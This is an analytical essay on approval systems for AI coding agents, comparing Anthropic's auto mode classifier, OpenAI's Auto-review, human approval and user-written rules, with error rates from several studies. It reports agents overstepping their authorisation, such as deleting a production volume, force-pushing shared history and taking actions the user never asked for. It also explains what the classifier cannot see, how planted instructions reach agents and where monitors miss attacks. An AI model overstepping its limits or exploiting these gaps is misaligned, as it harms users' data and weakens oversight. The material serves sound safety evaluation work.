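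OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex, its coding agent, in April 2026. Codex works in a sandbox, and a second model reviews only requests to do something outside it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the sandbox keeps the same limits, and the model replaces the person who would approve requests to cross them. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. With manual approval, the user would have been prompted for each of the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after three.

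Auto mode doesn't need a sandbox, so more depends on the classifier's judgement.

### What auto mode reviews

Many actions never reach the classifier. Reading files and searching text can't change anything, so Claude Code allows them immediately. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, because reviewing each edit would slow routine coding and the developer can inspect and undo the changes later. Narrow allow rules, such as one for a code formatter, still apply. Deny rules and explicit ask rules also apply, and Claude Code checks them before it consults the classifier, according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*.

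In auto mode, Claude Code drops broad allow rules for unlimited shell access, interpreters such as Python, and the "run" commands of package managers (programs that install and start other software). If these rules stayed in place, the most dangerous commands would skip review. Claude Code restores the rules when the user switches to another mode.

The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. In a case like the PocketOS deletion, the agent could open the file containing the token without review, because it would only be reading, but the command that used the token to delete the volume would go to the classifier. Under Anthropic's default rules, the classifier should block irreversible destruction and searches for usable credentials, so it might well block the command even without information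 about what the volume held.

Anthropic describes a two-step review. The classifier, instructed to block when in doubt, first outputs a one-word verdict. The action runs if the classifier allows it. Otherwise, the classifier reviews the same material again, reasoning through the case before making the final decision. Most actions pass the first step, so few have to wait for the slower second one.

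The instructions tell the classifier to judge an action by its effects, however the agent writes the command. If the agent saves a script and then runs it, the classifier has to evaluate the script's contents. This deals with the main weakness of rules based on command text. The instructions also list more than 20 kinds of action to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, turning off logging or deploying code to production. They allow a few exceptions, including installing software that the project already lists as required.

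The classifier still needs some of the upkeep that critics dislike in fixed rules. By default, it trusts only the working folder and the online copies of the project that the user has configured. Anthropic warns that the classifier will block routine transfers to a company's own cloud storage until someone adds that storage to the settings.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason, with an instruction to find a safer method and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the agent is running unattended with no way to ask, the program ends.

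### What the classifier doesn't see

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations from this input because an agent that has gone wrong may argue persuasively for what it is about to do. It might claim, for example, that the files are its own or that the user agreed earlier.

Claude Code also withholds tool results from the classifier, and these results are where planted text usually enters. Suppose an agent reads a file containing an instruction to send the project's secret keys to a web address, and follows it. The classifier never reads the file, so the planted text can't influence it, but it still checks the attempt to send secret keys to an address the user never mentioned. A separate program scans tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads them.

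Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs to the classifier. Including the explanations and results made it worse at catching overreach. Given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that the user had clearly requested.

Without the results, the classifier lacks information a careful person would want. In the "cancel my job" case, for example, it can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps. Auto mode now checks whether a repository is public or private before the agent sends code there. The classifier also gets the repository's current status before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved changes to the code.

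Sub-agents need an extra check because the classifier treats the main agent's instructions to them as user messages, so anything the main agent made up would seem authorised. Auto mode therefore reviews the instructions before the sub-agent starts, while it can still compare them with the user's request. It reviews the sub-agent's actions again at the end, but if it finds a problem, it only attaches a warning to the results.

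### Error rates on Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Test set | Error measured | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

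The slow check removes most of the false alarms, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the fast check had stopped.

The effect of these rates on a user depends on how often the agent attempts something dangerous, which Anthropic doesn't report. If, for illustration, one in every 1,000 reviewed actions is dangerous, then 10,000 reviewed actions include 10 dangerous ones and 9,990 harmless ones. On average, the classifier misses 10 × 0.17 = 1.7 of the dangerous actions and blocks the other 8.3. It also blocks 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40 harmless ones, so about five in six blocks are mistakes. The fast check alone would miss fewer than one dangerous action on average but block about 850 harmless ones.

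If one action in 100 is dangerous, then out of 10,000 actions the classifier blocks 83 dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones, and misses 17 dangerous ones. Most of the blocks are now correct, but ten times as many dangerous actions get through.

The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, which by a standard calculation is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. The test set is small because Anthropic could add a case only when Claude had attempted something dangerous in a real session and either an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the fast check, so the classifier may do worse on new cases.

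The 5.7% is statistically firmer, since it comes from 1,000 cases. But those cases were artificial and covered only one kind of harm.

OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic overreach cases and 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases in three categories of attack. It approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests. These numbers don't show which of the two products is better, because each company wrote its own tests.

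### Mistaking a remark for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier saw the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

In one example, the user says "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent decides to force-push, which overwrites the shared record of changes and can destroy other people's work. The user asked for tidying but didn't mention overwriting the record. In another, the user has approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treats that approval as permission to do it again. Anthropic says the classifier finds "approval-shaped evidence" and doesn't check whether the user accepted the possible damage.

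Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good. People rarely name every step they want, so a classifier that required explicit consent would block much of what they meant to allow, while one that infers consent will sometimes infer it wrongly.

An outside test also showed the weight that auto mode gives to the user's words. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) instructed Claude to propose particular tool calls so that they could record the classifier's verdicts. When they put the instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call, so they had to move it to the system prompt to get a meaningful result.

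This could be dangerous when someone tricks the user into giving the instruction, as in Anthropic's exercise with the stolen cloud keys. Anthropic has since added "hard denies", actions that the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request, such as sending secrets to an outside address. A user who wants to send them anyway must leave auto mode or run the command personally. The classifier still has to recognise the action as a leak.

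### AmPermBench's ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests that were easy to misread. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old jobs or deleting stored files. The requests vary in how precisely they name the target, how many items they could cover and how much harm a mistake would do. An answer key lists what the user has authorised in each case.

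The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond the user's authorisation. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through (81.0%), including 51 file edits inside the project, which it doesn't review. Of the actions the classifier did review, it allowed 64 of 91 unauthorised ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 authorised ones (31.9%).

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these rates with Anthropic's 17%, because they placed authorised targets next to very similar unauthorised ones, whereas Anthropic collected its cases from ordinary work. Their test systems were also simulated, and when the agent couldn't find the usual program for a job, it often edited a file instead. That probably increased the share of actions that skipped review. A language model graded the actions, though a person who checked 50 of the grades agreed with 44.

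The classifier missed a larger share of unauthorised actions when the request named a single target (94.4%) than when it could cover many (77.6%), although part of this difference came from the mix of tasks. A command that deletes a dozen things looks risky by itself, but one that deletes a colleague's branch looks routine unless the reviewer has the list of branches and owners. That list is in the tool results, which the classifier doesn't receive.

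The classifier became stricter when the stakes were higher, but not much more accurate. Its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while the share of authorised actions it blocked rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of requests safely in auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

The test used Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026, before Anthropic made several of its improvements. However, *Shall We Approve?* (2026) notes that permitted file operations inside the working folder still skip the classifier in version 2.1.288.

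Sharma and colleagues tested auto mode on clearer requests, using the tasks in AgentDojo. They measured the share of calls it allowed that were unnecessary for the task, giving more weight to calls that could do more harm. Auto mode's weighted share was 30%, compared with 8% to 13% for Progent, AC4A and two other systems in their standard configurations. It also refused the fewest legitimate calls, at most 2.5%, while the others refused between 5% and 40%.

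Auto mode's designers wanted to stop destructive actions without interrupting people, not to enforce least privilege, so a high score for unneeded calls isn't surprising. But a user who switches from strict rules to auto mode would give the agent more freedom.

### Can anyone audit it?

A security team can read a deny rule and know what it will do next month. The team can also print the classifier's default instructions, but can't be sure from them how it will judge a particular command. Ji and colleagues add that the classifier is proprietary and may change between versions.

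Trębacz and colleagues reply that a separate reviewer is easier to evaluate and monitor than a decision made within the agent's own reasoning. A company can run it on a large set of saved cases, then track how often it refuses actions and how often users overrule it. OpenAI has also published Auto-review's code, although readers can't tell from the code alone why the model approved a given request.

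Another objection is that a model may give different answers to the same question. Sharma and colleagues ran auto mode three times on identical input, and any two runs agreed on 95.4% to 95.9% of verdicts. For three systems in which a model writes the rules or the program first, agreement ranged from 91.2% to 98.1%, so variation isn't unique to classifier review. But unlike a classifier's verdicts, a written policy can be read and corrected before the agent starts work.

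Trębacz and colleagues accept the loss of consistency in order to judge actions in context. They say Auto-review does not guarantee security, and their own testers misled it into approving commands. They also do not present it as protection against a model that hides its intentions, since such a model could make its requests look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox. They recommend monitoring the agent's reasoning as well.

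Companies that let a second model approve actions can keep fixed rules for the actions they most want to prevent. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three customers that combine the two. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, use deny rules to block the most dangerous commands. Gusto, a software company, sends requests to its tool servers through a proxy that restricts the agent's permissions before auto mode reviews anything. One of Gusto's engineers still checks every tool call himself when he works on production systems. At Garner Health, a manager has told auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

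Anthropic chose these customers for its own website, so they are unlikely to be typical. It also cites Gusto's finding that about 10% of sessions included a refusal as evidence that the classifier is useful, but judging that requires knowing how many refusals were correct. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, and these errors are independent, a session with 26 reviewed actions has about a 10% chance of at least one refusal even when the agent does nothing wrong.

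## Who catches more dangerous actions, a person or a model?

In Anthropic's March test, auto mode's classifier missed 17% of overreaching actions. That could still be an improvement if the person it replaces misses more. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, people did far worse than auto mode on the same commands.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

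The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89.0%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and neither blocked 110.

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
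| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a company had used both a person and auto mode, and stopped a command whenever either one blocked it, it would have stopped 137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6%. Having a person read every prompt would have added about half a percentage point to what auto mode caught alone.

The testers rarely caught what auto mode missed, which is where a second reviewer with a low detection rate can still be useful. They blocked only 5.2% of the commands auto mode let through (6 of 116), compared with 14.6% of those it blocked (137 of 937). The commands that got past auto mode's classifier were apparently harder for people to catch too.

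The testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts closely because they have seen so many. But Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor decided when to insert the command. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, which would explain part of the drop.

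The testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue also can't explain most of the misses unless it sets in very quickly.

### How far the result carries over to real projects

The testers had little to lose, because the code wasn't theirs and deleting a folder in a test environment wouldn't have hurt them. A developer has more reason to read a command that could erase their own database. But people who know that someone is evaluating them may take more care than usual. I would guess that having little to lose affected the testers more than being evaluated did, though the experiment can't show that.

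The setting alone is unlikely to account for the whole difference. Even if developers on their own projects were four times as attentive as the testers, they would block about 54% of such commands, still well short of 89%.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the product. Its article doesn't list the dangerous commands or report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the same sessions. A reviewer that refused everything would have caught every dangerous command. Auto mode clearly doesn't refuse everything in ordinary use, but a fair comparison needs the rates of both missed dangerous commands and blocked harmless ones from the same sessions.

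The choice of "clearly dangerous" commands also matters, because many harmful commands look ordinary. *Shall We Approve?* gives the example of a command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a project. Depending on a file in the project, the command deletes either only files that the build can recreate or the source code and its history. A person or model reviewing only the command can't tell which it will delete.

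The researchers tested six existing systems on tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that destroyed a file. Between 35.3% and 94.1% of these tasks ended in harm, depending on the system. One of the six was auto mode, but it used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so its result doesn't measure Anthropic's product.

Anthropic's experiment also didn't test the main reason for asking a person, which is that users know what they meant. The vendor's command was unrelated to anything the tester intended, so the experiment didn't cover the ambiguous requests on which auto mode did badly in AmPermBench.

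Finally, the experiment tested one kind of prompt, a routine request among dozens of others. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw a prompt organised around the action's consequence refused about 76% of unsafe requests. The tasks differed too much to compare that figure directly with 13.6%, but a low result with one prompt design doesn't mean people can't catch more with another.

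### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. The rate alone doesn't show that many users click without reading, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses exactly the dangerous ones will approve 99.9%.

The 39% rejection rate for plans is more informative, because people have to read a plan to disagree with it that often. Many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, since a developer may just prefer another approach.

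Plans may get more attention because they are rarer or because they contain more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that plans and diffs (displays of the exact lines a change adds or removes) give users the most information. Most approval prompts in released products show a raw command on a single line. Anthropic's figures can't show whether rarity or content matters more, so it is unclear whether a company should show fewer prompts or redesign them to be more informative.

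One survey suggests that people check some permission requests more carefully than others. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". They then surveyed 115 practitioners. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected.

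Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about seven types of agent action, such as reading sensitive files and running destructive commands. Sixty-four percent often approved at least one type without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Being careful about code evidently doesn't make someone careful about commands, even though a command can delete data without leaving a trace in the code.

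Developers who inspected diffs were an exception. They were less likely to let through four of the seven types, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. The survey can't show whether inspecting diffs made them more careful or whether they were more careful to begin with.

Warning developers about the danger may not help much. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to review requests less closely.

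Both surveys rely on people's accounts of their own habits, and neither sample is representative. If anything, respondents probably overstate their care.

In many incidents, nobody reviewed the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example naming a script without showing what it would do. Some reports involved both problems. These counts don't measure how risky either practice is, but they suggest that the alternative to a classifier is often no review rather than careful review.

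### What Android's permission screens showed

People were ignoring permission requests long before there were coding agents. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) studied the screen that Android phones then showed before installing an app. The screen listed what the app could use, such as the internet connection or the contact list, and the user could accept everything or cancel.

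In an online survey of 308 Android users, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The researchers also watched 25 people in a coffee shop choose and install apps on their own phones. The participants didn't know the study was about security. The researchers excluded one person who had never completed an installation without help. Of the other 24, four looked at the permissions, ten didn't look but knew the screen listed them, and ten had never noticed them.

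Three of the ten who knew about the list said they used to read it but had stopped. Felt and colleagues suggest that warning fatigue was the reason, since about 90% of apps triggered such a warning. One woman worried about apps that asked for her location until she found that many did. This is habituation, a weakening response to something a person sees repeatedly. The study didn't measure it directly, because it observed each person only once or twice.

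Reading the list of permissions wasn't enough either, since only eight of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. Developers probably understand shell commands better than most phone users understood permission labels, but they see many more prompts, usually while trying to do something else.

But five of the 25 people in the coffee shop could describe a time when they had cancelled an installation because of the permissions. Felt and colleagues hoped that people like these could protect others by posting reviews of suspicious apps. Reviews work less well for agents, because an agent may write a command for one project that only one developer ever sees.

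### Harm in flagged production sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to the use of their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10, one for how severe any harm was and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

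Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested.

Unlike the experiment, these figures come from real projects with real stakes. But they are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions, and the pipeline may flag one mode more often than the other. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 63 of which cause serious harm, and the pipeline flags all 63. If it flags 1,000 manual sessions in total, the harmful share is 6.3%. If it flags 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because longer sessions set off more minor alarms, the share is 2.4%. These shares would match the published figures even though the risk is the same in both modes.

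The users also differed. Auto mode didn't become the default until August, so its users in May and June had chosen it, and they may have worked on different projects. Many users had also written allow rules, which let matching actions run without a prompt, so a person may not have seen some of the harmful actions in manual sessions.

Like the classifier, the grading model may mistake a remark for consent and record the resulting harm as something the user had asked for. This would hide some of auto mode's failures while leaving more of manual mode's visible. Having people grade a sample of sessions, without knowing which mode each came from, would help show how much this affects the results. Anthropic reports no such check, and it doesn't give the number of sessions.

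### The Trajectory Labs test of prompt injection

Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test how well Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex resist planted instructions. The test used the versions publicly available on 17 July 2026. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts, and did not show Anthropic the scenarios. Outside the test, a successful attack could have led to fraud or the theft of private data.

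None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Forty-two of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

With permission checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. If that average covers the same three models and each faced all 720 attempts, it amounts to two successes in 2,160. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol with full access succeeded 19.03% of the time (137 of 720), and Auto-review prevented about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The test is therefore better evidence of the benefit of OpenAI's reviewer than of Anthropic's, although fewer attacks succeeded against Anthropic's models.

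Trajectory Labs gave both products the same browser tools, which lacked the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. Anthropic acknowledges that the results therefore mainly measure the underlying models. The attackers had refined their attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, so none of the tested models had faced them before. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic says the new version could change the results.

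No attack succeeded in any of the 72 scenarios, but by a standard calculation the success rate on new scenarios of the same kind could still be as high as about 4%. This calculation counts scenarios rather than runs, which is safer because ten runs of one scenario are not ten independent attacks. A determined attacker would also look for other kinds of scenario.

In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and found some that the classifier missed. Anthropic used some of these to improve the classifier, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Anthropic had seen and a separate set it hadn't. On the unseen set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic can correct every user's reviewer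 at once, which is an advantage over retraining every user, but a new weakness also affects everyone.

Neither test had people reviewing the same attacks, so they can't show whether a person would have done better.

### Replies to the study and an experiment that could settle the question

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, replied the day after Anthropic published its results. He accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious software package that a project's instructions present as a normal part of running its tests. He preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Later that month,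 Willison reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found a successful attack.

No independent team appears to have repeated the 1,053-tester experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) also compares human approval with automated review, but its participants were not programmers.

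A better experiment would follow developers for several weeks as they use an agent on their own projects. They would agree beforehand that the tool might show them a staged request, without knowing when or what kind. The request would fit their current work, and they would have every reason to think that approving it would run the command. The tool would intercept the command so that nobody lost data.

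The researchers would randomly assign the developers to four kinds of review. The first group would get today's prompts for every command, and the second would get a handful of prompts that show an action's effects. The third would use auto mode, and the fourth would use auto mode but also have to approve actions that are hard to undo. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) explains why the number of prompts has to vary, by contrasting a reviewer who reads each of five requests with one who approves the three-hundredth by reflex. The staged request would also have to come at a random time, so that differences in session length between developers could not explain a fall in attention.

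The fourth group would answer the question that matters most to a company already using auto mode, which is how much a person adds. If auto mode stops 89% of dangerous actions and a person catches a share r of the rest, together they stop

89% + 11% × r.

In Anthropic's experiment, r was 5.2%, which gives the 89.6% calculated earlier. If a rare, well-designed prompt raised r to 50%, the total would rise to 94.5%, and the number of dangerous actions that got through would fall by almost half.

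The existing estimate of r comes from only 116 commands, and a standard calculation gives a plausible range of about 2% to 11%. Researchers could measure r more efficiently by staging actions they know the classifier allows, including ones that depend on what the user meant. They would also need to stage similar-looking harmless requests and record how many each group refuses and how long the decisions take.

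## Can users set limits in advance and see what they have granted?

People answer most permission requests in the middle of a task, when they want the agent to continue. They could instead decide beforehand what the agent may do and let a program apply those decisions. The people who tried ConLeash liked setting limits this way, but that doesn't show that such limits protect people better than prompts do.

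### What people did with their own rules

Ting Yan tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, an August 2026 experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each participant supervised an agent through a simulated day in which it sorted an inbox and calendar, arranged a ride to the airport and tidied up trip plans.

The agent proposed 18 actions. Eleven, such as booking a $35 ride, were necessary for what the user had asked. The other seven were overreach: calling the airport to confirm the flight, adding $12 of travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions, reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

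Participants in one group allowed or denied every action themselves. For another group, a model had judged in advance whether each action fitted the request. It allowed eight actions and referred ten, including all seven that overreached, to the participant. Unlike Claude Code's auto mode, this model never blocked anything, so participants still decided every case of overreach.

The last group set standing rules before the day began. Participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

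| | Approved every action | Model referred some actions | Set their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time on decisions, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group with rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, it blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the group with the model (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but the time saved was too uncertain to count as a benefit. All three groups let the agent complete nearly all the necessary actions.

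Participants left most decisions for later, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules (81.4%), "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 participants faced 245 overreaching actions. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 led to prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran, participants had therefore approved 89.9% in response to a prompt.

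Postponing the decision doesn't fully explain the result, because the group without rules also decided on the day and did better. People who had written rules were more likely to say yes to each of the seven actions. Some of this may come from who saw the prompts, since someone who had chosen "never" for private information didn't get a prompt about their bank account. But even counting the actions that rules settled automatically, 60.4% of overreaching actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40.3% in the group asked to approve every action. Perhaps people who had set rules assumed that any action they were still asked about was within bounds. This is a guess, since participants weren't asked.

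Better choices would have helped only a little. Both actions involving private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking anything necessary, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only ten chose "never". The other categories mixed wanted and unwanted actions. "Spend money", for example, covered both the airport ride and the insurance. Someone who chose "never" throughout would have stopped all seven overreaching actions, but also six of the 11 necessary ones. "Ask" is a reasonable answer to such a broad question when a person doesn't yet know what the agent will propose.

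Yan therefore suggests narrower rules based on what the user repeatedly approves. If someone keeps approving messages to the same colleague, the software could offer to allow those without asking, but still ask about new recipients. It could also show examples of what a rule would cover before the user chooses it.

Rules about consequences also require a program that identifies what each tool can do. Yan built one in which Claude Sonnet 5 reads a tool's name, description and arguments, then labels the tool's possible actions. On 100 tools it hadn't seen before, many deliberately difficult, its action labels exactly matched those of human annotators for 69%. In a simulation with "never" rules, 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked got through. Sending uncertain cases to the user lowered this only to 11%, because the model was confident in most of its mistakes. The experiment itself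 used labels that a person had checked, so these errors didn't affect its results.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

Yan's study is a single-author preprint. The participants spent about 11 minutes on a scripted day with no real money or messages, and it's easier to add $12 of insurance when you aren't really paying for it. That should have affected all three groups, though, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

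The assignment to groups is a bigger concern, because Yan assigned the first participants at random but later recruited more people only for the group with rules. Without the late recruits, the gaps were slightly larger, at 25.0 points against approving everything and 19.0 against the model. However, that sample of 94 had only 16 people in the group with rules, about half of what an even split would produce. If more people gave up when they had to set rules, those who stayed may have been more agreeable than the people in the other groups.

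Whether the extra approvals were mistakes is also debatable. Yan counts an action as overreach if the original request didn't call for it, but someone who has read "add $12 travel insurance" and clicked "allow" has arguably authorised it. In the group that approved everything, 88% agreed to the call to the airport, which many travellers would consider helpful. The results show that people with rules let more extras through, but they don't show that those extras harmed them.

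Even so, people may expect their rules to limit the agent to the task. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, with no reliable differences between groups, so those with the weakest protection did not notice that anything was missing.

### Predicting the user's answer

If people won't commit to rules, a program could try to learn from their answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues recruited 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant. Participants decided whether it could share particular data with particular tools, such as passport details with a travel-booking service. They could choose to always share, share once and be asked again next time, refuse once and be asked again next time, or never share.

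The prediction system combines collaborative filtering with a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini. Collaborative filtering, the technique behind many shopping recommendations, predicts a person's choice from the choices of people who have answered similarly. The language model receives the filter's most confident predictions, the user's earlier answers, and some personal details, such as their age range and how much they trust AI.

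The combined system correctly predicted 85.1% of choices. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when Wu and colleagues counted only its most confident predictions, but those covered 25.9% of requests. A user who relied only on those predictions would still have to answer about three-quarters of requests.

With no earlier answers from the user, the system's accuracy was 66.9%. Sharing everything would have been slightly more accurate, because 69.3% of the choices in the data were to share. But that would have exposed everything users wanted to withhold, while the system would have shared 30.6% of it. Accuracy rose to 77.7% when the system had the user's answers from one to four earlier tasks.

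The user can reverse a wrong refusal later, but may not be able to retrieve data that the system wrongly shared. In 100 requests with the same mix of answers as the study, the user would accept 69 and refuse 31. At the system's error rates when it predicts every request, it would wrongly refuse about ten of the 69 and wrongly share data for about five of the 31.

The accuracy figures also leave out the hardest cases, because Wu and colleagues tested the system only on "always" and "never" answers. On average, participants chose "always" for 33.8% of the data and "never" for 10.7%, so for more than half of it they wanted the assistant to ask again. They were deferring the decision, like the participants who wrote "ask" rules for Yan. The system was also weakest on some of the data that matters most. It predicted every choice about hobbies correctly, but only 59.1% of choices about payment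 details, where it usually refused when the user would have agreed.

### Why a correct prediction isn't permission

Predicting that a user would agree is different from having their authorisation, which is a decision they have made. If an assistant sends a passport scan because a model predicted that the user would agree, the user has no chance to notice that the recipient is wrong, and no one can later point to a person who approved it. A company might accept that for music preferences but not for passports.

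A system that perfectly copies a user's data-sharing choices will also copy the user's mistakes. Nearly all participants (97%) shared data that a task didn't need at least once. When they wrongly believed that a piece of data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time.

An accurate prediction of what a user would share can still violate least privilege, which depends on what the task requires. For example, someone who usually lets travel services see her passport may be booking a domestic flight that doesn't require one. Even if she would agree to share it, the booking service would get data it doesn't need. An attacker could exploit this by making a request resemble those the user normally accepts.

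People also give different answers at different times. Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants about examples of overreach, such as an assistant reading private messages that they hadn't asked it to open. Later, 56 prompts concerned overreach that matched an example to which the participant had answered "never". Participants approved 24 of them. A predictor could be designed to reproduce either the calm answer given beforehand or the one given in the middle of the task, but measuring its accuracy isn't enough to determine which the user would want it to follow.

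Wu and colleagues would keep users involved by sending uncertain requests to a person and letting users correct the assistant or withdraw permissions. Their proposal covers only access to data, not actions such as deletion, and leaves enforcement to other software. Predictions seem safest when the system uses them to suggest a narrow rule, which it applies only after the user confirms it.

### From the user's choice to an enforced rule

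There are usually several steps between a user's choice and an agent's action that the user doesn't see. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set their own permissions, and divided the process into specifying a policy, deriving a rule from it and enforcing that rule.

Suppose a user types "don't email anyone outside the company". A model may turn this specification into a rule that allows only addresses ending in the company's domain, which a program then enforces by checking the recipient of each email. Unless the software displays the rule, the user can't tell whether it blocks contractors or allows a former employee whose address still works.

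The proposals make different trade-offs between effort and precision. Six accept instructions in ordinary language, which are easy to write but can be ambiguous. Others offer fixed choices such as "always", "once" and "never", or structured rules like Progent's. One, AgentSpec, lets users write their own code. Five predict a policy from the task or other context instead of asking the user for one.

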